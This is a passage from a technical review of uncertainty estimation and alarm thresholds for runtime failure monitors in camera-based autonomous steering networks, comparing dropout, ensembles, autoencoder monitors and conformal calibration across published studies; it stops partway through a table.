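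Binning also discards the distance between angles. If the probability is split evenly between 2.00 and 2.25 degrees, all three measures can have the same values as when it is split evenly between −10 and +10 degrees, even though the variance of the angle is 6,400 times larger in the second case.

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a real racing car. The network sorts the track ahead into seven classes, from hard left to hard right, and the car uses entropy to adjust its speed. Average entropy was 2.45 when the network confused a hard right with a medium right and 2.31 when it confused a hard right with an easy left, which is far more dangerous. The test set had only 184 ordinary images, so each average probably rests on very few cases, but the definition of entropy doesn't account for how dangerous an error is.

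The same study compared three kinds of network. An ordinary neural network classified 68% of the images correctly and generally had low entropy, which suggests overconfidence. A Bayesian neural network classified 57% correctly. A random-set network did best, at 76%. This kind of network can assign belief to a group of classes, such as "easy or medium left", without dividing the belief among the individual classes. It also separated ordinary images most clearly from 268 deliberately confusing ones, which had fallen or randomly placed cones.

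### What each method requires

| Method | Retraining | Change to the network | Networks in memory | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Only if trained without dropout | Dropout stays on | 1 | 5 to 128 in the studies above |
| Deep ensemble | Several networks from scratch | None | Usually 5 | 1 per network |
| Predicted variance | Yes, with a new loss | One extra output | 1 | 1 |
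| Evidential regression | Yes, with a new loss | Four outputs instead of one | 1 | 1 |
| Noise propagation with dropout | No | Every layer also carries a variance | 1 | 20 |
| Steering bins with dropout | Yes | 200 outputs instead of one | 1 | 128 |

A company that buys a steering network as a sealed unit cannot use any of these methods. Ensembles don't change the network's design, but training them requires the original recordings. The other methods require access to the layers or the training process. For a team that trains its own small steering network, an ensemble is probably the easiest method to start with. It requires no new loss or choice of dropout rate, and the extra memory is negligible.

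Research from 2025 and 2026 still relies largely on these older methods, but with planners, researchers must also decide what to measure. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that generates many candidate paths for the same scene. Each path has eight points, and the spread of the resulting 16 coordinates is hard to interpret, so the method first converts each path into a desired speed and a direction. It then uses only the variance of the speed as its main score, partly because the direction calculation depends on the speed. That score would miss disagreement between paths that have the same speed but head in different directions, which is the disagreement that matters most for steering.

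## Setting the alarm threshold

An uncertainty score has no natural cut-off, so engineers have to set the threshold using scores from recorded drives. They usually use only drives in which nothing went wrong, and set the threshold so that a small, chosen share of normal driving sets off the alarm.

### From frames to windows

Scores fluctuate from frame to frame, so most monitors give one score to each short window of frames. Suppose nine of the ten frames in one second score 0.04 and the tenth scores 0.09. The mean is 0.045 and the maximum is 0.09, so with a threshold of 0.065 only the maximum raises an alarm. Grewal and colleagues used only the maximum, because the mean had given less promising results in earlier work. The mean seems better suited to steering, since one bad frame hardly moves the car, but brief spikes may often be the first sign of trouble, and averaging hides them.

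Smoothing the scores also delays the alarm. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) compares the average of the last few scores with the threshold, so that one odd frame doesn't set off the alarm. If the score jumps from 0.04 to 0.08 and stays there, a ten-frame average passes the 0.065 threshold only at the seventh high frame. At ten frames a second, this shortens the lead time by 0.6 seconds.

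Filtering alarms can be worth the delay. *LSRE* (2025) describes a monitor for dangerous traffic situations that filters its alarms with hysteresis, which usually means using one threshold to raise an alarm and a lower one to clear it. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, the filter cut false alarms from 8.29% of frames to 0.98%.

### Fitting a Gamma distribution

Stocco and Calzana's monitor, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The score is the mean squared difference between the two images. If the error at each pixel roughly follows a bell curve, the sum of the squares roughly follows a Gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for positive numbers:

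$$f(x)=\frac{\beta^\alpha}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,x^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta x}$$

Here α sets the shape, β sets the scale, and Γ(α) makes the total probability 1. The mean is α/β and the standard deviation is √α/β. The threshold then takes three steps:

1. Record normal driving and compute the scores.
2. Find the α and β that make those scores most probable. No formula gives α directly, so a computer finds it by repeated approximation. Then β is α divided by the mean score.
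3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate ε and place the threshold where a share ε of the fitted curve lies above it.

In Stocco and Calzana's example, α is 15 and β is 392, so normal scores average 0.038 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The threshold is 0.056 for a 5% false alarm rate, 0.065 for 1% and 0.076 for 0.1%.

The fit worked well for a target false alarm rate of 5%. In new drives under normal conditions, the best autoencoder raised false alarms in 4.6% of windows. For a 1% target, the actual rate was only 0.2%, so the threshold was higher than it needed to be, which lowers recall.

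Grewal and colleagues applied the same procedure to uncertainty scores, with false-alarm rates as low as 0.001%, or one false alarm in about 28 hours of one-second windows. But they had only one sunny simulation per benchmark to fit the curve to, and a threshold for such a rare event depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. The argument from squared pixel errors also doesn't apply to the window maxima of an ensemble's variance, so the Gamma curve is just a convenient choice there.

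The threshold also has to be fitted to the same unit as the alarm, whether that is a single frame or a window of frames. If 1% of frames exceed the threshold independently, then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of ten-frame windows contain at least one such frame. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports a smaller increase in real driving, where a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms per short interval gave 5.3% per interval but 10.0% per window.

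### False alarms per hour

An hour contains 3,600 one-second windows, so a 1% false alarm rate gives 36 false alarms an hour, and a 0.1% rate gives 3.6. These false alarms tend to cluster because neighbouring windows look alike, so a driver might notice fewer separate alarms.

As in the earlier counting example, precision falls as failures become rarer. If π is the share of windows that precede a failure, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

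$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

The table assumes a recall of 95% and one window to flag per failure.

| Failures | Precision at 1% false alarms | At 0.1% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 2.6% | 21% | 96% |
| One in 10 hours | 0.3% | 2.6% | 73% |
| One in 100 hours | 0.03% | 0.3% | 21% |

With one failure in 100 hours, even a monitor that catches 95% of failures at a 0.1% false alarm rate raises about 380 false alarms for every correct one. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.00026% for half the alarms to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take more than 300 hours of driving without a false alarm, even if all the windows were independent.

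Stricter thresholds also miss more events. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used recordings of everyday assisted driving to train models to predict when drivers would take back control. With one false alarm allowed per hour, the best model caught 28% of takeovers, even though its inputs showed the driver starting to brake or steer. Without those inputs, and with the recording cut off at least a second before the driver acted, recall was at most 2%. Many takeovers are routine and unrelated to steering failures, so these figures don't carry over directly to a steering monitor, but they show how demanding a limit of one false alarm per hour can be.

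### Normal driving or labelled failures

A threshold fitted to normal driving needs no recordings of failures, which are scarce and expensive to collect. It keeps false alarms near the chosen rate as long as future normal driving resembles the recorded drives. It doesn't control recall, so if failures have the same distribution of scores as normal driving, a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate catches only 1% of them.

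Engineers who have labelled failures can choose the threshold that works best on them. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a search for the threshold with the highest F₁ score, which weights precision and recall equally. Choosing a threshold this way assumes that future failures will resemble the labelled ones and be about as common.

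Which threshold has the higher F₁ depends on how common failures are. Suppose a low threshold catches 90% of failures with 1% false alarms, and a high one catches 60% with 0.1%. In a test set with 50 failures among 1,000 windows, the low threshold has the higher F₁, 0.86 against 0.74. With 50 failures among 100,000 windows, the high threshold does, with 0.33 against 0.08.

In practice, researchers mix the two approaches. Grewal and colleagues fitted every threshold to sunny driving, but they tried five false alarm rates and reported each method at the rate that scored best on the failures. Engineers have to choose a rate before they know which failures a car will meet, so a monitor would probably perform somewhat worse on the road.

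### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming a Gamma curve or any other shape. It starts with N calibration scores and one new score, and assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the N + 1 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank, so, as Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, write,

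$$P\left(s_{\text{new}}\le s_{(k)}\right)\ge\frac{k}{N+1}$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the k-th smallest calibration score. Rounding (N + 1)(1 − ε) up to a whole number gives the k that keeps the chance of a higher score at or below ε. With 99 normal drives and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A 1% limit requires the largest of the 99, and a 0.1% limit requires at least 999 drives.

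These have to be separate drives, because successive seconds of one drive are too alike to count as exchangeable. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple solution, taking the highest score from each successful run so that the limit applies to whole runs. If a run is a ten-minute lap, a 5% limit means about one false alarm in 200 minutes, whereas 5% of one-second windows would mean 600 in the same time.

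The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 drives that engineers might have recorded. For the set they actually have, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about 2 percentage points.

The same reasoning can limit missed failures. If the threshold is set at the lowest score among 19 recorded failures, the chance that the next failure scores below it, and is therefore missed, is at most 1 in 20. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) recommends about 30 unsafe cases for a 5% miss rate, to avoid setting the threshold too low. A conventional statistical bound would need about 600 cases for the same rate at 95% confidence.

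The smaller number gives a weaker guarantee, under which misses can be correlated, so that one missed failure makes the next more likely. Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to individual drivers, who rarely face more than one collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. In their tests on two real driving datasets, misses were not highly correlated.

The guarantee holds even for a useless score. An alarm based on random scores would meet the 5% limit on misses, but it would also go off in about 95% of safe moments. An alarm can also come too late to help, so Feldman and colleagues calibrated on data from 0.25 seconds before each simulated failure. For a steering monitor, the calibration could use scores from three seconds before the car leaves its lane.

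### Calibrated chances of failure

A calibrated probability of failure would make the threshold much easier to choose. If a missed failure is 99 times as bad as a needless alarm, the car should raise the alarm whenever that probability exceeds 1%.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, trained networks to use recent camera images to estimate the chance that a vehicle would be safe a set number of frames later. They tested the networks on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small physical Donkey Car. The estimates were often overconfident, so the team corrected them using separate data. One method, isotonic regression, replaces the estimates with observed frequencies while keeping their order. For one network predicting 90 frames ahead on the Donkey Car, the correction reduced the average gap between predicted and actual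 safety from 28 percentage points to 7.

The team then used conformal prediction to bound the remaining error. They sorted the predictions into bins of equal size and drew many random samples from each bin. For each sample, they computed the gap between the average prediction and the share of cases that were actually safe. They set each bin's bound so that the gap stayed within it for about 95% of the samples. A prediction of 80% with a bound of 6 points gives an interval of 74% to 86%. On test data, between 96% and 99% of the errors fell within the bounds, against a target of 95%.

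The bound covers only the average of a bin, so a predicted 80% chance of ending safely can be perfectly calibrated even if half the cases in the bin are certain to end safely and the other half have only a 60% chance. The bounds are also wide, averaging 9 percentage points for the racing car and 6 for the Donkey Car, which is far too imprecise for an alarm that should go off at a 1% risk.

### Guarantees for Bayesian steering networks

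A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights (the adjustable parameters) instead of a fixed value for each. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) used Bayesian networks based on PilotNet to steer a car in CARLA, and estimated two probabilities by sampling.

*Probabilistic safety* is the chance that the car stays within a safe region for a set time. Each sample is a complete simulated drive, which either stays safe or doesn't. *Decision confidence* is the chance that a network with randomly drawn weights would choose a steering command close to the one the car is about to use. Here each sample is a new set of weights applied to the same image.

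In both cases the share of successes in n samples estimates the true probability. A Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far such a share can stray, gives the number of samples required:

$$n>\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

With that many independent samples, the estimate is off by more than θ with probability at most γ. For 95% confidence, n is 738 for an error of at most 0.05 and 18,445 for an error of at most 0.01. A safety estimate of 1.00 with a margin of 0.05 still allows a failure in one drive out of 20, so this method can't certify the very low failure rates that matter on public roads.

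The team chose thresholds for the live alarm by hand after watching how uncertainty rose in simulated drives towards a parked car. Decision confidence below 0.7 triggered a standard warning, and confidence below 0.6 triggered a severe one. High mutual information triggered a separate warning when confidence was still above 0.7. In unfamiliar conditions, stopping on these warnings raised the estimated safety of one network from 0.00 to 0.90. In familiar conditions, the car never stopped needlessly.

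The guarantee for decision confidence covers only agreement between versions of the network, which can all be wrong together. Probabilistic safety has a guarantee about driving outcomes, but only in the simulated scenarios that the team sampled. On a roundabout, the safety estimate for a network with Monte Carlo dropout fell from 0.87 to 0.58 when the team included rain. The formula was valid both times, but each estimate applies only to the mixture of weather sampled.

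### When conditions change

The other guarantees have the same weakness, because they all assume that new drives resemble the calibration drives. Even a small change in conditions can cause many more false alarms. If light rain raised every score in the Gamma example by 25% without making the steering worse, the 1% threshold would produce false alarms in about 9% of windows, or 330 an hour instead of 36.

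Stocco and Calzana saw a similar effect when they added rain, snow, fog and darkness. For their best autoencoder, false alarms rose from 4.6% to 11.9% of windows at the 5% threshold and from 0.2% to 5.2% at the 1% threshold. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) also reports a rise for a monitor of conflicts with other road users, from 0.34 false alarms a minute in city driving to 7.5 on unfamiliar highway recordings. Part of the system looked for a yellow centre line, which those recordings didn't have.

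A change in the images can also make a monitor miss danger. Mao and colleagues tested a network that judges from an image whether the racing car is safe. It called 0.4% of unsafe cases safe on normal images, but 53% on distorted images produced by their forecasting network. Adapting the judging network to each new image, without labels, reduced this share to 7%.

Retraining the steering network can make a threshold outdated, even on the same road in the same weather. The new network produces different scores and steers the car to slightly different positions, which changes the images it receives. Michelmore and colleagues therefore prefer to estimate uncertainty from drives by the network they intend to use.

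When engineers know what has changed, they can use conformal methods to recalibrate the threshold with only a few dozen failures. They can also set separate thresholds for clear weather, rain and night, each with its own guarantee. The car then has to recognise which of these conditions it is in, and any condition missing from the recorded data has no threshold of its own.

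## How well uncertainty predicts steering failures

Even a well-chosen threshold is useless if the uncertainty score doesn't rise before a failure. The most direct evidence for camera-based steering comes from two studies in the Udacity simulator. A 2018 study found a modest link between uncertainty and failure, while a 2024 study reported that ensembles detected almost every failure. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted as safe driving.

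### An early test on 200 images

In their 2018 study, Michelmore and colleagues trained two versions of PilotNet, one that output a steering angle and one that chose among 200 bins of steering angles. At about 15 mph, the first crashed about twice a lap and the second up to once. These crashes let the team test crash prediction without changing the weather.

The first test was whether uncertainty was higher when the steering was wrong. For 200 images, a program drew a straight line from the car in the direction of the predicted angle, about as long as three seconds of travel. A person labelled the prediction unsafe if following the line would take the car off the road. For the network that output an angle, the variance over 128 dropout passes separated unsafe from safe predictions with an AUROC of 0.64, not far above guessing. For the network that predicted a binned angle, mutual information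 reached 0.77. A threshold that caught 81% of the unsafe predictions also flagged 28% of the safe ones.

With only 200 images, these figures are imprecise. If 40 of the predictions were unsafe, for example, each AUROC would have a margin of error of about 0.1, so chance could explain part of the gap. The networks also differed, so the uncertainty measure may not account for the whole gap. The labels are rough too. A car with a fixed steering angle follows an arc, and this network received about six images a second, so it had many chances to correct the steering within the three seconds. Some predictions labeled unsafe may have been followed by ordinary driving.

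The second test used crashes in the simulator. The team compared mutual information at a fixed interval before each crash with its values in normal driving, and found that an interval of three seconds worked best. The threshold they chose flagged 73% of the crashes and 28% of the normal moments. With one check per second, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in an hour of safe driving. Even if the car crashed once a minute, only about 4% of the alarms would be correct.

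For the first five crashes, the study also reports when uncertainty first crossed the threshold. In four of them, this happened 6.5 to 7.5 seconds before the crash. These early crossings are weak evidence of advance warning, because 28% of normal moments also exceed the threshold. If successive seconds were independent, any seven seconds of normal driving would have a 90% chance of at least one crossing. The clearest peak in uncertainty came between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before the crash, but a monitor can detect a peak only after it has passed.

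### Ensembles against dropout and two other monitors

Grewal and colleagues tested more methods on many more failures. They used existing recordings of simulated drives in which versions of DAVE-2 steered at 30 mph and left the track 265 times. The drives fall into three groups:

- *Severe weather*: 21 laps with rain, snow, fog or changes between day and night, including combinations.
- *Moderate weather*: ten laps each in milder rain, fog and snow, without strong changes in light.
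- *Faulty networks*: drives in sunshine by networks with deliberately introduced training faults.

To compute the uncertainty scores, the team trained new copies of DAVE-2 on more than 32,000 sunny images and kept only those that could drive several laps without a mistake. They tried 63 combinations of dropout rate and number of passes, and 30 ensembles of up to 120 networks. Dropout worked best at a rate of 5%, the lowest they tried.

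They compared these methods with the autoencoder monitor SelfOracle and with ThirdEye, which flags unusual maps of the regions that influence steering. The main measure was the F₃ score, which weights recall more heavily than precision. The table gives averages over the three groups and over alarms one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F₃ | Time per image |
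|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 0.76 | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 0.90 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 | 79% | 96% | 0.92 | under 5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 0.94 | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 0.75 | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 0.66 | 105 times as long as ensembles |

Five networks did almost as well as 50 and took 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor, well within the 33 milliseconds available at 30 frames a second. The networks ran in parallel on its eight cores, so a smaller computer in a car would probably take longer. The ensemble of 50 used only 1.37 gigabytes of memory.

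Dropout was slower because it needed more passes, and its F₃ score was not significantly better than SelfOracle's. Increasing the number of passes to 128 raised the time to 46.9 milliseconds without improving the score, which was 0.74, so noise from too few passes was evidently not the main problem.

### False alarms in severe weather

The averages hide large differences between the three groups of drives. Each cell below gives precision first and recall second.

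| Monitor | Severe weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 22% / 96% | 26% / 83% | 63% / 95% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42% / 100% | 91% / 89% | 100% / 92% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 42% / 100% | 96% / 92% | 100% / 95% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 91% / 90% | 98% / 93% |
| SelfOracle | 72% / 95% | 44% / 84% | 65% / 57% |
| ThirdEye | 19% / 94% | 12% / 75% | 43% / 95% |

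In severe weather, the ensembles of 5 and 10 raised about 14 false alarms for every 10 correct ones. They still had an F₃ score of 0.87 because F₃ weights recall heavily. An alarm that was always on would score 0.53 if a tenth of the windows preceded a failure. SelfOracle scored 0.92 there, beating these two smaller ensembles, although the paper's summary says that ensembles won under all conditions.

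The 42% precision also seems inconsistent with the threshold, which the team set to give false alarms in 0.1% of normal windows. At that rate, 1.4 false alarms per failure would require about 23 minutes of normal driving for each failure, or almost four hours for ten. The team had one normal simulation for each group, so the real false alarm rate must have been far above the target.

The paper is unclear about where these false alarms occurred. It says in describing the method that they come from normal sunny drives, but when discussing the results it attributes the low precision to measurement in abnormal conditions.

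Precision rose from 42% with 10 networks to 100% with 50, but the thresholds were fitted to a single normal run, so the rise may be due as much to that fit as to the extra networks. In moderate weather, 50 networks did no better than 5.

Perfect precision in such a test is only limited evidence that false alarms are rare. If the normal run lasted ten minutes and produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.5% of windows, or 18 an hour, even if the windows were independent.

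As with the target false alarm rate, the team chose the dropout rate and the number of passes by their results on the same failures. This probably matters little for the ensembles, which did well at every target rate. Dropout did worse when the target was stricter than 1%, a serious weakness because even a 1% rate produces many false alarms.

### Detecting bad weather or predicting a failure

If the false alarms do come from sunny drives, a detector that only recognised bad weather would get a perfect score in the first two groups. It would flag every failure, since all of them happened in bad weather, and raise no alarms in the sun. In severe weather, the ensembles matched its recall, with 100% at all three lead times.

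The other two groups tell us more, because recall there depended on how close the failure was:

| Monitor | Moderate weather: 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Faulty networks: 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 100% | 86% | 63% | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 70% | 100% | 96% | 81% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 98% | 79% | 100% | 97% | 87% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% | 97% | 81% |
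| SelfOracle | 98% | 91% | 62% | 82% | 49% | 41% |
| ThirdEye | 87% | 75% | 62% | 99% | 97% | 91% |

A monitor that detected only the weather would have the same recall one and three seconds before a failure, so the ensembles' scores must also have risen as the failure approached. However, the early warnings are the least reliable. Three seconds ahead, which is enough time to avoid a failure at this speed according to earlier work, the ensembles missed 21% to 30% of the failures in moderate weather. Two seconds ahead they missed hardly any, but by then the car is only about 27 metres from the failure.

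The drives by faulty networks are the best of the three tests because the weather was sunny throughout, so a monitor that only detected changes in weather would have caught none of the failures. The ensembles caught 92% to 95% of them with almost no false alarms, while SelfOracle caught 57%.

However, the faulty networks steered during these drives, and the ensembles scored the recorded images afterwards. The ensembles consisted of separately trained, sound networks, so their disagreement can't measure the faulty network's own uncertainty. The disagreement more likely came from the odd positions into which the faulty network had steered the car, which would also explain why recall was highest just before the failure.

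This result is still useful for a monitor that runs alongside a separate steering network, but it doesn't show whether an ensemble's uncertainty can predict its own mistakes while it is driving. In Michelmore's study, the uncertainty came from the same networks that did the steering, and its link to steering failures was much weaker. That study also drew its safe and unsafe images from the same kind of driving, which makes them harder to tell apart than a sunny lap and a snowstorm.

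### Collisions with other road users

In Grewal's study, a failure meant leaving the track. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether uncertainty also predicts collisions, using planners and recordings of real city driving. A plan counted as a collision if it would bring the car within one metre of another road user in the next three seconds, which was true of about 8% of plans.

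For two planners, UniAD and VAD, the uncertainty score was the variance in the planned position three seconds ahead across an ensemble of five models. Its AUROC was 0.60 for UniAD and 0.63 for VAD. Dropout, tested only on UniAD, had an AUROC of 0.64 on the recordings and 0.50, no better than guessing, in closed-loop simulations of dangerous encounters. The simulations covered only 14 scenes, so the true value there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.63.

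The risk of a collision depends on where other road users are, but the spread of the planned paths doesn't account for their positions. Five plans with different speeds have a high variance even on an empty road, where there is nothing to collide with. The variance is zero if all five plans follow the same path through an undetected stopped bus.

Xiong and colleagues also checked each network's plan against that network's predictions of where other road users would be, and used the share of the five networks that predicted a collision as the score. This raised the AUROC to 0.82 for UniAD and 0.70 for VAD. But the same check on a single planner scored 0.79 and 0.72, so most of the improvement came from taking other road users into account.

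The comparison is a little unfair to ensembles. The team kept the parts that interpret the camera images fixed and retrained only later parts, so the five members could hardly differ in what they detected on the road. In Grewal's ensembles, every layer differed. Dropout was also limited to four passes through one part of the planner, though ten passes raised its AUROC only to 0.67. Five complete planners might predict collisions better, but they would take far more computation to train and run than five copies of DAVE-2.

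*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* gives indirect evidence from another planner. It reports a simple rule that brakes when the speeds of 128 candidate paths vary too much. On long simulated routes, the rule reduced collisions with vehicles only from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre. This small effect suggests that the variation in speed failed to identify most dangerous situations, although braking may also have been the wrong response or have come too late.

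### Uncertainty over a whole drive

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, published in October 2026, reports a much stronger link between uncertainty and failure. The driving network learned through self-play, which means it shared a simulated road with copies of itself. Half of the simulated drivers also earned rewards for making their neighbours more uncertain, which gave the others difficult situations to practise on.

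After training, the researchers ran the network in 10,000 new traffic scenes with up to 32 vehicles each. They sorted about 113,000 drives into tenths by dropout uncertainty and counted a drive as a failure if the vehicle collided, left the road or did not finish. The failure rate rose steadily from 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth to 14.96% in the most uncertain.

An alarm for the most uncertain tenth of drives would be less useful than the fifteenfold increase suggests, since 85% of those drives went well. The study's separate rates for the three kinds of failure add up to about 3.6%, so that tenth contains roughly 40% of all failures, and the alarm would miss the other 60%.

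The researchers also fitted a curve that converts uncertainty into a probability of failure. On new scenes, the predicted and actual failure rates differed by 1.4 percentage points on average. That error is small for a drive with a 15% risk, but too large for an alarm that should go off at a 1% risk. A low calibration error also doesn't show that the curve can distinguish dangerous drives from safe ones, since assigning every drive the same 3.6% risk would bring the error close to zero.

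The task also leaves out much of what makes camera-based steering hard. The network receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and the shape of the road as numbers, so it doesn't have to detect lane markings in fog. Its uncertainty score combines disagreement about the next action with disagreement about how well the situation will turn out, which a steering network doesn't predict. The analysis also assigns one uncertainty level to a whole drive, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty rose in time for a warning or only once the vehicle was in trouble.

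### Uncertainty as a guide to hard scenes

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, used uncertainty to compare whole networks. As in Codevilla's work, the aim was to predict from recorded images how well a network would drive. They gave more weight to errors on images where the network was uncertain. In its simplest form, the measure is

$$\text{weighted error}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i^{\gamma}\,\lvert\hat y_i-y_i\rvert$$

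where $u_i$ is the variance over several dropout passes for image i and γ sets how strongly that variance counts. With γ = 1, an error of 2 degrees adds 0.2 to the sum if the variance is 0.1, and 4 if it is 2. The full measure combines absolute and squared errors.

The team tested the weighted error on 82 variants of TransFuser, a planner that uses a camera and, in some variants, a laser scanner. Each variant drove 36 routes in CARLA and received a driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Ignoring the sign, the weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. Using an ensemble instead of dropout raised the correlation to 0.80.

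Some of the 82 variants were networks with 10% to 30% of their units switched off while driving. This probably made the variants differ more in quality than a set of finished networks would, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation. Switching units off might also favour a measure based on dropout. But when the team applied one network's uncertainty weights to all the others, the correlation was still between 0.67 and 0.73.

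The weights don't need to come from the network under test, so they seem to mark scenes that are hard for all the variants. That would be useful to a runtime monitor, but a scene can be hard without the current command being wrong.

Aich and colleagues also tried the measure on small physical vehicles with camera-only networks, which are closer to the steering networks discussed here. In short staged encounters with traffic lights and moving toys, it tracked driving performance better than the other measures did. On a longer outdoor route, it was the best predictor of whether the vehicle completed the route, but ordinary average error better predicted the driving score.

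The weighted error can help engineers choose which network to put in a car, but it can't serve as an alarm because it requires the human driver's command for every image. While the car is driving itself, only the uncertainty weight $u_i$ is available, and the correlation of 0.69 does not show how well that weight alone would predict a failure.

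## Monitors that use other signals

Most uncertainty scores come from comparing several versions of a steering network, so they miss mistakes that all the versions share. A monitor can instead check how unfamiliar the camera image is, which regions of it influence the steering, or how much the steering command changes when the image changes slightly. Developers can also train a second network on examples of failure.

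### Unfamiliar images

SelfOracle measures only how unfamiliar an image is. Its autoencoder trains only on ordinary driving, so it should reconstruct ordinary roads well and other scenes badly.

An autoencoder for two-pixel images might store only the average brightness and give both pixels that value. This works well if the training images are evenly lit. An image with brightness 0.6 and 0.5 is rebuilt with 0.55 for both pixels, a mean squared error of 0.0025. If a shadow falls across half the view, giving 0.8 and 0.2, both pixels are rebuilt as 0.5 and the error is 0.09, which is 36 times as large. But dense fog that turns both pixels to 0.5 gives an error of zero, even if no training image contained fog. A real autoencoder stores far more than one number, but it can still easily rebuild a plain image unlike any it was trained on.

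The score is also an average over the whole image, so small objects hardly affect it. If a pedestrian covers 1% of the pixels and the error there is ten times as large as elsewhere, the average rises by only 9%. In the Gamma example, this would raise the average normal score from 0.038 to 0.041, far below the 1% threshold of 0.065.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the paper that introduced SelfOracle, compared it with DeepRoad, an earlier method of checking camera images. SelfOracle had about twice the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. But as Grewal and colleagues point out, SelfOracle's only link to the steering network is that both train on the same images. It gives an image the same score whether the steering network is sound or faulty, which helps explain why it caught only 57% of the failures by faulty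 networks.

The autoencoder monitor did no better with a modern driving model. *Drive the Thoughts* tested it on Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA that outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a sentence explaining it. The researchers trained new autoencoders on about 126,000 images and set the alarm threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate. They tested the monitor on 100 plans, nine of which people had judged unsafe. A simple autoencoder flagged three of the nine, along with 16 of the 91 safe plans, a false alarm rate of 18%. A more elaborate one flagged three safe plans and none of the unsafe ones.

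Nine unsafe plans are a very small sample, and the test may have favored SelfOracle. The simulator rebuilds its scenes from recorded drives, and its images develop visual flaws when the car leaves the recorded route. Those flaws raise the reconstruction error, but a real camera would not produce them.

A novelty score can be uninformative even when it is computed from a planner's own features instead of raw pixels. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* measured how unusual the internal image features of VAD, a planner, were relative to its training scenes. The AUROC for predicting bad plans was 0.50 for features from the front cameras and 0.53 for VAD's top-down description of the scene. The training and test scenes came from the same collection of city drives, so most of the bad plans probably arose in scenes that looked ordinary. For LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes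 from camera images, the best novelty score had an AUROC of 0.73.

### Unfamiliar attention maps

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to the network's response. For each frame, it computes an attention map, which marks the image regions that influence the steering, and turns the map into a score. One version averages the map's values. Another passes the map through an autoencoder and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

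The two versions can give different results. Suppose the map normally gives the lane marking 0.8 and the guardrail 0.2, and in one frame the values swap. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the first version does not detect the swap. An autoencoder that still rebuilds the usual map has a mean squared error of 0.36 on the swapped one.

In simulated drives with bad weather, poor light or deliberately damaged networks, ThirdEye predicted 98% of failures up to three seconds ahead. Recall alone is a weak measure, since an alarm that is always on reaches 100%. In Grewal's later comparison, only 24% of ThirdEye's alarms were correct. Part of the difficulty is that an unusual attention map can be appropriate, since roadworks should draw the network's response away from the old lane markings. The network can also give a wrong command when the map looks familiar.

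### Comparing commands on changed images

A monitor can also measure sensitivity directly. It makes several slightly altered copies of the live image, for example one darker, one brighter and one blurred, and runs the steering network on each. If f(x) is the command for image x and $T_k(x)$ is the k-th altered copy, a simple score is the largest change in the command:

$$S(x)=\max_k\left|f(T_k(x))-f(x)\right|$$

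Engineers then set a threshold from normal drives, as they do for any other score. Unlike the fog tests, this method needs no clear image of the same scene. It also works on a network that a company has bought without access to its internals, provided the network accepts altered images.

The two-pixel network from the gradient example, δ = 8 max(0, x₁ − 0.4) + x₂, shows both the idea and its main weakness. The table compares a clear image with one whose left pixel has darkened from 0.5 to 0.3.

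| | Clear image | Left pixel darkened |
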